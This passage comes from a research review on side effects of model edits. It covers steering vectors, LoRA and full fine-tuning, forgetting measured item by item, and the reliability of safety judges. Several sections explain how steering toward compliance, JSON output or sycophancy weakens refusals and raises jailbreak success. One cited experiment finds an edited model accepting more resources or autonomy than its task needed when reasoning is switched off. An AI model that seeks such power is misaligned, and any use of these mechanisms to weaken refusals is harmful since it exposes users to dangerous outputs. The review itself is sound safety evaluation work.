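Asymmetry only loosely limits how well a symmetric measure can predict cross-effects. If the two effects have opposite signs in a quarter of the pairs, the best possible symmetric measure gets one sign wrong in each of those pairs, so it still predicts 87.5% of the signs correctly. Cosine similarity does much worse than this limit requires. It explained at most 19% of the variance in cross-effects on behaviours held out from the fit, and the best of several refined versions reached 23%, so most of its failure must have a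 cause other than asymmetry.

### Forecasting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues instead treat the steered behaviour differently from other behaviours that steering may affect. A steering vector describes what the developer adds to the activations, but the effect on another behaviour depends on how later layers transform that addition and how that behaviour shows up in those layers. The team estimated both using 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers per model.

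First, they fitted a probe r for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the activations four or five layers after the one they steer. Then they fitted a matrix W that predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the steered layer. The forecast for the effect of steering A on behaviour B is

(W v_A) · r_B

The matrix maps the vector to the later layer, and the probe measures how far the result points towards behaviour B. If the number is positive, steering should strengthen B, and if it is negative, steering should weaken B.

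A small example shows how this allows for asymmetry. Suppose that W changes nothing, and that activations have only two dimensions:

| | Steering vector v | Probe r |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| Behaviour B | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

Steering A changes B by (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = 0.5, and steering B changes A by (0, 1) · (1, −0.5) = −0.5. The two steering vectors are perpendicular, so cosine similarity would predict no effect in either direction.

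They tested the method by checking whether it had forecast the right sign for the 10% of effects it forecast to be largest. The sign was right 68% of the time for Gemma-3-4B, 78% for Gemma-3-12B and 71% for Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50–58% of the time. The test covered only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably.

The advantage over cosine similarity is much less clear. Cosine similarity got the sign right in 66%, 75% and 67% of cases on its own most confident tenth of predictions, and the differences between the methods could easily be due to chance. The new method was significantly better at ranking side effects from most positive to most negative in five of six comparisons. Unlike cosine similarity, it also works for behaviours that have no usable steering vector.

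The forecasts are worse at finding the largest effects. At the strictest setting they caught only about a fifth of them, although they got the sign of those right at least 90% of the time. How much a behaviour moves depends mainly on the behaviour itself, because some are sensitive to almost any steering. A list of the most sensitive behaviours identified the large effects better than the forecasts did, but drawing up such a list requires steering the model many times first. A developer could use the forecasts to decide what to test, but not as a substitute for testing.

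### Refusals that hold until someone attacks them

Ong and colleagues measured how strictly a model refuses borderline requests, but not how well its refusals withstand deliberate attack. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé found that this difference matters. They used five methods to steer four chat models towards less over-refusal. Each method used harmful requests as a control so that the vector would not weaken proper refusals. They also chose the steering strength that best separated compliance with harmless prompts from compliance with harmful ones.

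They then measured the share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests, first worded plainly and then combined with 25 known jailbreak prompts. The table gives each model's original score in percent, followed by the change in percentage points, as a range over the five methods:

| Model | Harmless prompts answered | Safe responses, plain requests | Safe responses, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 97 (−10 to +1) | 55 (−30 to −19) |
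| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 88 (−3 to +5) | 60 (−18 to −5) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 (+16 to +32) | 95 (−8 to +1) | 92 (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 (+9 to +18) | 92 (+4) | 60 (−16 to −10) |

Every method made every model easier to jailbreak, though the models mostly kept refusing plainly harmful requests. MMLU and GSM8K scores did not fall significantly, except that one method cut Qwen's scores by 29 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. A developer who checked only general ability and ordinary refusals would usually have approved the edit. Goyal and Daumé describe Llama-3.1-8B's loss as 35–55%, but this is relative to its original score of 55%, so the loss was 19 to 30 percentage points.

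The pattern extended beyond refusals. Steering models to rely on a supplied document over what they had learned in training worked, but it also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant documents.

Goyal and Daumé explain the loss by examining activations in Qwen. Harmful requests with a jailbreak attached lay close to harmless ones, so a vector that encourages compliance with harmless prompts encourages compliance with disguised harmful ones too. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of one layer in one model, but the idea is easy to make precise. Suppose that a model refuses whenever some internal score w · h is above a threshold. Steering changes that score to

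w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

so it shifts every request by the same amount, α(w · v). Let the threshold be 1, and let a plain harmful request score 3 and its jailbroken version 1.2. A shift of −0.5 leaves the plain request at 2.5, where the model still refuses, but takes the jailbroken one to 0.7, where it complies. Tests on plain requests miss the loss because those requests started far above the threshold.

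### Vectors made from harmless data

Without Goyal and Daumé's precautions, refusals of even plain requests can fall sharply. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who has only harmless data and wants a more useful model. They made a compliance vector from 100 everyday instructions paired with either a refusal or a helpful opening. They made another vector for writing in JSON, a structured data format that programs can read, by comparing prompts with and without an instruction to use it. The compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless prompts in all three models tested, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points.

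The researchers then gave the models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench in their original wording. The compliance vector raised Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. Refusals of harmless prompts fell only from 2% to 0%, so the developer would have gained almost nothing. The compliance result is not very surprising, because the researchers made that vector by reversing a refusal vector. The JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's attack success rate from 0% to 11.5%, which is more worrying because output format has no obvious connection with harm.

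Both vectors also helped an automated jailbreak attack. Its success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 77% to 95% with the compliance vector and to about 89% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks improved by 4 to 14 points, but Xiong and colleagues tested those on only 50 requests, so a 4-point gain represents two requests.

To explain this, they draw on Qi and colleagues' finding that refusals depend on the first few words of an answer. When they compared the steered and unsteered models' token-by-token predictions on harmful answers, the gap was widest at the start. An answer in JSON begins with a bracket, so a vector that favours JSON makes "I cannot" a less likely opening. They also report that about 60% of harmful requests crossed into the harmless region of a two-dimensional map of the activations. Such maps distort distances, so the percentage is only illustrative.

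Personality vectors can have even larger effects, in either direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* used Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice method to compute nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness, hallucination and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. It applied them to six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured attack success on 100 harmful requests, worded plainly or placed in one of two simple jailbreak templates.

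On plain requests, steering typically changed attack success by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, the changes often exceeded 30 points, and the extremes were a rise of 57 and a fall of 50. The abstract gives these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points, so a rise of 57 would take a 10% success rate to 67%. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made models easier to jailbreak, and steering toward coordination with other AIs made them harder to jailbreak. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect.

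The researchers state that general ability was virtually unchanged, but their figures support this for only some of the models. Llama-2-7B lost 4 to 9 points on MMLU with each of the three vectors they tested, in both steering directions. Qwen2.5-7B's score changed by up to 12 points, mostly upwards. Gemma-7B's score stayed at 22%, which is below chance, so a loss would have been hard to detect.

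### Does overlap with the refusal direction predict the damage?

The threshold formula suggests a simple safety check. If steering weakens refusals through the term w · v, a developer need only compare a new vector with the direction that governs refusal. The evidence for this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* looks strong. Vectors raised attack success when they pointed against the refusal direction and lowered it when they pointed along it. With one of the templates, the correlation between cosine similarity and the change in attack success was −0.92 to −0.95 in five of the six models. It was 0.15 in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, but that model showed a strong negative correlation on plain requests and with the other template.

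Ong and colleagues ran what seems to be the same check and found no positive correlation. If overlap matters, there should be one, because vectors that resemble the refusal vector should make a model refuse more strictly. The correlations were −0.09, −0.10 and −0.02. After adjusting for the strength of each vector, they were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and the upper limits of their 95% confidence intervals ranged from 0.06 to 0.19. These data rule out a correlation large enough for a useful safety check, though they cannot establish that it is exactly zero. Ong and colleagues conclude that a low similarity to the refusal direction is no evidence that a vector is safe.

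Both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the disagreement. In that model, their designs differed as follows:

| | *Safety Pitfalls* audit | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors compared with refusal | 9 | 46 |
| Refusal direction from | harmful and harmless instructions | prompts that bring out or suppress strict refusal |
| Prompts | 100 harmful requests | 96 mixed prompts, 16 of them borderline |
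| Outcome | attack success | refusal strictness, as scored by a judge |
| Correlation if overlap matters | negative | positive |
| Correlation found | −0.92 to −0.96 | −0.02 or −0.11 |

Jailbreaks cannot explain the gap either, because the audit found a correlation of −0.96 even on plain requests. The choice of prompts could explain it, since only one of Ong and colleagues' six prompt sets consists of borderline requests, and a model is unlikely to refuse a coding problem or a creative-writing task under any vector. Averaging over all six sets could have hidden a strong effect on harmful requests. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts do not test robustness to jailbreaks.

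The audit has a weakness too, because it tested only nine vectors. These fell into two groups, one pointing along the refusal direction and one against it. A correlation over two clusters is little more than a comparison of two groups, which might also differ in some other way that affects refusals. The 46 vectors that Ong and colleagues compared are a better sample of what a developer might want to steer.

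The refusal directions may also differ. The audit tested several candidates and used the one whose removal reduced the model's refusals most. Ong and colleagues' vector only had to pass the general test of changing the score for the behaviour it targeted.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would apply both sets of vectors at comparable strengths, compute each vector's cosine similarity to both refusal directions, and measure both outcomes on the same harmful and borderline requests. If cosine similarity predicted attack success for all 55 vectors, Ong and colleagues' null result would come from their prompts or their scoring. If it predicted attack success for the original nine but not for the other 46, the audit's correlation would come from its choice of vectors. If the result depended on which refusal direction was used, the check's reliability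 would depend on the method for finding that direction.

Even a strong correlation would not show that the overlap causes the damage. To test that, researchers would have to split each vector into the part along the refusal direction and the remainder, then apply each part separately at its original size. If overlap is the cause, the first part alone should reproduce most of the change in attack success, and the remainder should do little. The audit tested only the remainder. In the five larger models, the average change in attack success was about 15–25% smaller than with the full vector, so most of the effect remained without the overlap.

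They suggest two reasons. First, refusal may depend on several directions, and in the abstract as published in July 2026 they attribute the effect to overlap with a refusal "subspace". Second, later layers may turn the remainder back into something that affects refusal. Ong and colleagues' forecasting method could help test the second possibility, because the matrix W estimates what a vector becomes a few layers later. If the remainder still pointed against refusal after multiplication by W, a comparison at the steered layer would have missed most of the overlap, and both groups' results could be correct.

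## Does an unchanged benchmark score show that nothing was lost?

Many claims that a cheap edit did no harm rest on an average score that barely changed, as with MMLU under preventative steering. But an average can stay the same while a model loses some correct answers and gains others. If the model has forgotten a drug interaction, learning a physics fact doesn't help someone who asks about that interaction. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models question by question.

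### Counting the answers that changed

Harmon and colleagues define forgetting as the share of questions that a model answers correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Backward transfer is the share that it answers incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. The change in average accuracy is backward transfer minus forgetting, so neither number can be calculated from that change alone.

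Suppose that a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, before and after an edit:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

Average accuracy falls by one point, from 80% to 79%, but forgetting is 6%.

Some of the 800 correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among the k options. Random guessing produces one correct answer for every k − 1 wrong ones, so the share of questions answered correctly by luck is (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1), where a_pre is the accuracy before training. Here the 200 wrong answers imply about 67 lucky ones, which means that the model knew only 733 answers. A lucky answer looks like forgetting if the model later gets the question wrong. Harmon and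 colleagues assume that this happens at the model's overall error rate after training, 1 − a_post, which gives

F_chance = (1 − a_pre)(1 − a_post) / (k − 1)

In the example, this is 0.20 × 0.21 / 3 = 0.014, so corrected forgetting is 6% − 1.4% = 4.6%. Subtracting the same 1.4 points from backward transfer leaves 3.6%, so the correction does not affect the net change.

The same reasoning limits how much a model can lose, because it can lose only the knowledge it started with. The limit is 73.3% in the example, but it can be much lower for a weak model. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) reports that only about a third of its base model's MMLU accuracy reflected knowledge.

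A paired test can check whether the one-point drop is more than chance, using only the 110 questions whose results changed. If the edit had no overall effect, each of these questions would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √110, or about 10.5. The actual difference is 10, or 0.95 standard errors, which is well below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the drop is not statistically significant. This does not show that nothing was lost, because the 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 0.7.

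### Changed answers from an unchanged model

The chance correction is probably too small. It assumes that questions the model guessed on before training are no more likely than others to be wrong afterwards, but a model that did not know an answer before training will often still not know it. The model in the example guessed on 267 questions and got 67 right and 200 wrong. If it guesses again on the same questions, about 50 of the right answers will become wrong and about 50 of the wrong ones will become right, even if its knowledge has not changed. On this assumption, corrected forgetting is about 1%, not 4.6%.

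Random sampling causes further changes even when the model is not guessing. Harmon and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.6, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. If it answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that it is right on one run and wrong on the next is p(1 − p), or 24% for p = 0.6. An unchanged model would show forgetting equal to the average of p(1 − p) over all the questions.

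Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this average the prediction variance and distinguishes it from data variance, which comes from the choice of questions. Always taking the model's most likely token removes the randomness, but, as Wang notes, only for exactly the same model. Even a trivial edit could change the answer to a question on which two options were almost tied.

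The solution is to run the unedited model at least twice and count the answers that change between runs. If two such runs differ by 50 losses and 50 gains, an edit that produces 60 losses and 50 gains has added little to the changes that sampling already causes. If the unedited runs differ by only five in each direction, the edit caused most of the 60 losses. Repeated runs can also identify which answers the model lost. A question that the model got right in all ten runs before the edit and in none afterwards is a much clearer loss than a single changed answer.

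### What the item-by-item counts found

Harmon and colleagues applied their method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. They studied the main stages by which developers turn one model into another, not small safety adapters or steering vectors. These are some of their totals, corrected for chance, as percentages of questions:

| Training | Resulting model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
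|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning, from a chat model, little data | s1.1-7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| | s1.1-32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, from a chat model, more data | INTELLECT-2 (32B) | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| | Nemotron Code Reasoning (7B) | 17.7 | 6.7 |
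| | OpenMath2 (8B) | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Instruction tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's average corrected accuracy by only 0.6 points, even though about one answer in nine went from right to wrong. Forgetting was 5.9% in science and technology but 25.3% in a "culture" category made up of two tasks, on sports and film recommendations. Part of the change may come from the prompts, because Harmon and colleagues gave the base model worked examples and the chat model none.

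Overall, though, they found much less forgetting than earlier research, which often trained a model on one task after another and reported severe losses. Most training stages in this study caused low to moderate forgetting, and larger models generally forgot less. OpenMath2 and the code-reasoning models, which had narrow training data, were among the exceptions. Merging the weights from before and after training did not reliably help. In one case the merged model repeated words and often failed to reach an answer.

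The INTELLECT-2 result gives a rough idea of how much noise remains after the correction. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training changed this model little, yet the model lost 1.3% of answers and gained 1.4%. Weaker models guess more often, so their noise is probably larger, and some of the 7.7% for s1.1-7B may be noise. The small standard deviation on that figure, 0.2 points, does not rule this out, because random changes would occur at about the same rate in every run.

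Some apparent forgetting was a change in how models presented their answers. Code-trained models sometimes put the answer inside a program, where the marking software could not find it. Others answered multiple-choice questions with the correct number instead of the letter of that option. The code-trained models also seemed to forget far more when given an ordinary chat prompt than when given worked examples. Harmon and colleagues therefore caution that forgetting, as they measure it, does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the knowledge.

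Item-level counts on multiple-choice questions can also miss damage to refusals. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training made s1.1-32B much more likely to answer harmful questions. But Harmon and colleagues found that the same training slightly improved the model's corrected score on safety and truthfulness, from 64.5% to 65.4%. That score came from multiple-choice questions about ethics, law, common misconceptions and safety, and a model can recognise the safe option in such questions but still comply with a harmful request.

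### How small a loss a test can detect

Wang compared many pairs of models and found a useful approximation. When each model answers each question once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about

√(a(1 − a) / N)

where a is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. To find the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, multiplies the standard error by 2.8. For four common tests this gives:

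| Test | Questions | Assumed accuracy | Standard error (points) | Smallest change detected 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 50% | 9.1 | 26 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 50% | 3.9 | 11 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 70% | 2.0 | 6 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 70% | 0.4 | 1 |

The true error can be smaller when an edit changes few answers. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B's one-point loss on MATH-500 after LoRA safety training is not evidence of harm and is only weak evidence of harmlessness. The 10.8-point loss after full fine-tuning is far too large to be this kind of noise.

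Developers can detect smaller changes without writing new questions. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, researchers who compare only average scores can tell two models apart if they differ by about 11 points or more. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already recommended both techniques.

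Refusal tests are often much less precise. Kaplan used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench and found that a change had to be at least 11 to 23 points to be detected reliably. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many requests, so detecting the 3.7-point rise that Tang and colleagues found under preventative steering would take roughly 300 to 1,400. Adding requests would not reduce the variation between training runs.

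Kaplan also shows that a precise result under one setting may not hold under another. Kaplan used LoRA to train Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions, three-quarters of them with subtly harmful answers. Kaplan then asked the model about situations in which it could gain more resources or autonomy than a task required. With reasoning on, the rate at which it declined differed by only 1.2 points from that of a model trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it declined 30.4 points less often. A test with reasoning on can therefore miss a large change, though the experiment does not show how often alignment edits cause such damage, because its training data were deliberately harmful.

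### Safety scores that change for the wrong reason

An unexpected change in a safety score can also be misleading. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for four chat models, with one to eight billion parameters, on five harmless datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K, Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning), ARC and BoolQ. The last two call for very short answers, a single letter in ARC and "true" or "false" in BoolQ. The researchers tried two ranks and two choices of layers, and tested each model after each of five epochs.

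The safety test combined 1,840 harmful requests from several benchmarks. The classifier Llama Guard 3 checked whether each response was harmful, and a second classifier, built for SORRY-Bench, checked whether the model had complied with the request.

Models trained on ARC and BoolQ often gave the same kind of short answer to the safety requests. Asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, one version of Llama-3.1-8B replied "FALSE". Llama Guard classified this as unsafe, although the reply gives no help with the request. As measured by Llama Guard, training on ARC raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses from 6.8% to 35.8%. Much of this rise is probably incoherent text misclassified as harmful.

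The model had instead partly lost the ability to respond to ordinary requests in sentences, even though its accuracy on ARC rose from 86.4% to 91.0%. The ARC score did not reflect this loss, and the safety score made it look like a weakening of refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a separate language model. Incoherent answers tend to have high perplexity.

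The two classifiers sometimes disagreed even when the training data called for full sentences. After training on Alpaca, models generally complied with more requests than they answered harmfully, because some answers were helpful but safe. In Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose. The results also depended on the choice of requests. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails, according to the same classifier.

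The result also depended on when training stopped. Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the end, both eight-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they were originally, and Qwen3-4B was safer. Only Llama-3.2-1B remained less safe on average. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why refusals recovered.

This pattern could limit how far the results of Cao and colleagues apply to longer training. Each of their fine-tuning runs used 1,600 examples, about an eighth of one epoch of the Alpaca set that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, so they may have measured harmful compliance near its peak. The weakened refusals they found would still matter to a developer who stops training that early, but longer training might have restored some refusals.

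### What SafeLoRA gained and cost

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve refusals during fine-tuning. SafeLoRA subtracts a base model's weights from those of its chat version to estimate which directions matter for safety. After ordinary LoRA training, it compares each layer's update with the part of that update along these directions. If the two differ too much, it keeps only that part. The method needs no extra training or data.

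For ordinary LoRA, the researchers chose the version with the highest accuracy on the new task. For SafeLoRA, they reported both the most accurate version and the one with the fewest harmful responses. Each cell gives accuracy, then the harmful response rate, in percent:

| Model and task | Original | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
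| Llama-3.1-8B, Science10k | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Science10k | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

SafeLoRA's benefit depended heavily on the model, the task and the version chosen. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the most accurate version more than halved harmful responses and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The safest version lost most of what the model had learned about arithmetic. Qwen3-4B improved on both safety and accuracy, while Qwen3-8B did worse on both after training on Science10k.

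The comparison somewhat favours the safest SafeLoRA versions. Versions chosen for the lowest harm rate among many noisy results tend to have been partly lucky, and they might do worse on new requests. It would have been fairer to compare them with the safest version of ordinary LoRA, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not report it.

### How far to trust the judges

Kaplan points out that a judge's errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison if the judge makes the same errors on both sets of answers. But an edit that changes the form of the answers can also change the errors, as happened when models began replying with single letters. The supportive refusals in *PSYCHOSAFE* may have caused a similar problem.

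Using several judges helps only if they agree about what they are judging. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge the same responses. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. In English, for requests about violence, crime or similar harms, alpha was 0.90 on whether a model had refused and 0.60 on whether its response was safe. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, the judges gave matching safety labels 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04.

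Raw agreement, the percentage of labels on which two judges match, can be high just because nearly every response gets the same label. Two judges that each independently label 97% of responses safe will agree about 94% of the time by chance. If a study reports only raw agreement, its judges may therefore be unreliable even when that percentage is high.

Cao and colleagues' main finding holds up well against these criticisms. Their two judges had a separate label for incoherent text, so gibberish did not count as harmful compliance. The judges also agreed closely on whether a model had complied. Their Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.96 for the seven ordinary models trained with LoRA and 0.86 after full fine-tuning, which made answers less fluent. Compliance with openly harmful requests is also the kind of judgement on which language models agree best. Nobody checked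 the labels by hand, so the judges could share some errors, but incoherent answers cannot explain the large rises in compliance.

Incoherence could make a model look safer than it is. If a model answers harmful requests with gibberish, its compliance rate will be low even though it has not refused. Researchers therefore need to report the share of incoherent answers alongside the compliance rate.

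### The minimum evidence for a claim of no side effects

No test can show that an edit changed nothing. A developer can show that any loss on the behaviours tested is probably smaller than a stated limit, which requires at least the following:

1. Set the largest acceptable loss in advance and use enough questions to rule out anything larger. If 11% of answers change, as in the worked example, limiting the net change to one point either way takes about 3,000 questions, even when the measured change is zero.
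2. Run the original and edited models at least twice each on the same questions. Report answers lost and gained, next to the changes between two runs of the original model. Include some questions that need free-form answers.
3. Measure refusals of plainly harmful requests, of jailbreaks and of harmless requests that look harmful. An edit can damage any one of these while the other two hold.
4. Use two judges with a separate label for incoherent answers, report their agreement corrected for chance, and have a person read a sample.
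5. Test every setting that users will have, including reasoning switched off. If the edit involved training, repeat the training with at least three random seeds.

With this many tests, some will show an apparent loss by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, twenty independent tests of a harmless edit would produce one false alarm on average. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can correct for the number of comparisons and estimate how many questions each test needs.

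## Does low rank itself protect earlier learning?

In most of the comparisons so far, LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning, both to reasoning during safety training and to refusals during harmless training, but in several it had also learned less. Low rank might protect earlier learning by confining the update to a few directions. Or LoRA might change the model less, in which case full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or fewer steps would protect it just as well. If the second explanation is right, the protection disappears once a developer trains LoRA long enough to learn the new behaviour thoroughly.

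### Learning less and forgetting less

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues ran the experiment that much later work builds on or disputes. They trained Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model without chat training, on either programming or mathematics. For each subject, they tried both further pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and instruction tuning on question-and-answer pairs for up to 16 epochs. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

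HumanEval and GSM8K measured what the model had learned. The average of three tests of common sense and school science measured what it had kept. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Training data | New skill, full | New skill, LoRA | Older abilities, full | Older abilities, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
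| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The new-skill scores are each method's best, and the scores for older abilities sometimes come from a different checkpoint. The LoRA figures are for rank 256, except the 50.9, which is for rank 64. Rank 64 scored only 41.7 on HumanEval after four epochs, so part of its advantage may come from learning less.

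A model that changes less will forget less, so Biderman and colleagues plotted older abilities against the new skill for every checkpoint to see whether LoRA or full fine-tuning kept more at the same level of learning. LoRA kept more when the models were trained on code, while full fine-tuning did slightly better on mathematics instructions. On raw mathematical text the two curves roughly overlapped, but full fine-tuning went on to reach much higher GSM8K scores without forgetting more. They found it difficult to conclude that the two methods offer fundamentally different trade-offs. Higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more, as one would expect if rank mainly controls how much the model changes.

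### Newer results on both sides

Results from 2026 differ on whether LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) and *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) report that LoRA caused much less. The two methods caused roughly equal forgetting in an experiment in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), and LoRA caused more in an experiment in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026).

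| Report | Model and training | Learning or training, full / LoRA | Loss, full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | BERT-base, four classification tasks in turn | Final accuracy 64.5% / 59.5% | 19.9% / 0.6% forgetting |
| Verma | 14B models, reinforcement learning on mathematics | 200 / 100 steps | AIME falls from 45.8% to 22.2% / stays at 46.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, questions it had answered wrongly | 549 / 551 questions learned | 703 / 705 questions lost |
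| Abonizio and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, clinical guidelines | 66.3% / 65.2% on open questions | 1.9 / 6.0 points on five other tests |

Pandey's result has the largest gap, but the LoRA models had learned very little. BERT is a small, older model that researchers mostly use to classify text. Pandey measured forgetting as the fall in accuracy on a task between the end of its own training and the end of the whole sequence. Adding those losses back to the final accuracies gives the average score immediately after training on each task:

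full fine-tuning: 64.5 + ¾ × 19.9 = 79.4%

LoRA: 59.5 + ¾ × 0.6 = 60.0%

The factor is ¾ because no training follows the last of the four tasks, so the model can't forget it. Always choosing the more common answer would also score about 60% on these tasks, so the LoRA models had learned almost nothing that they could forget. The learning rate is a likely cause. Pandey used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which trained classifiers to detect unsafe prompts, used that rate for full fine-tuning but one ten times higher for LoRA.

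Pandey also varied how many weights stayed frozen. Forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% were frozen, and training only the final classifier gave results close to LoRA's. Pandey therefore attributes the reduced forgetting to the frozen weights rather than to low rank. But the same pattern would appear if models with few trainable weights had learned little from the new training.

Verma's LoRA models were much larger, and the drop under full fine-tuning is well outside the variation between seeds. However, the LoRA run had half as many steps and stored its frozen weights at lower precision. Verma suggests that LoRA protected the model's long reasoning because its adapters did not change the embedding and output layers, which convert tokens into vectors and back. If that is right, full fine-tuning with those two layers frozen could give the same protection, and low rank would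 be irrelevant. Verma did not test this. Full fine-tuning changed the attention and MLP matrices more than twice as much as the output layer, relative to their original size, so the damage could equally have come from those matrices.

### Comparisons at equal learning

Yang and colleagues came closest to testing the disputed point directly. They divided questions from four multiple-choice tests into those that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly and those it got wrong, and trained it on the wrong ones. They then counted how many wrong answers became right and how many right ones became wrong. Rank-16 LoRA and full fine-tuning had learned almost exactly the same number:

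| Test | Learned, full / LoRA | Lost, full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 168 / 168 | 188 / 176 |
| MedQA | 191 / 193 | 264 / 286 |
| ARC-Challenge | 104 / 104 | 88 / 79 |
| CommonsenseQA | 86 / 86 | 163 / 164 |

This is good evidence that low rank does not always protect earlier learning, but Yang and colleagues used plain gradient descent for this comparison, while most developers use Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. With full fine-tuning on MedQA, the model learned 191 answers and lost 264 under plain gradient descent, but learned 704 and lost 181 under Adam. LoRA might therefore compare differently with full fine-tuning if both used Adam. The lost answers also came from the same tests as the training questions, so the experiment does not show what happened to unrelated abilities.

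Abonizio and colleagues measured unrelated abilities after training a chat model on about 70 million tokens of synthetic text, which other language models had written from 178 official Brazilian clinical guidelines. When one model wrote all the text, LoRA learned nearly as much as full fine-tuning, but its scores on five other tests fell three times as much on average. When four models wrote it, LoRA scored 77.1% on open clinical questions, compared with 86.3% for full fine-tuning, and still lost more on the other tests (7.7 points, compared with 4.7).

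LoRA's largest losses were on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. The score fell from 79.7% to 68.6% with text from one model and to 65.6% with text from four. Full fine-tuning lowered it to 75.8% and 69.3%, respectively. Chat models learn both to follow instructions and to refuse in post-training, so this loss is relevant to safety even though nobody measured refusals. The report does not give LoRA's rank or learning rate for this comparison, and a poorly chosen rate could explain the whole difference between the two methods.

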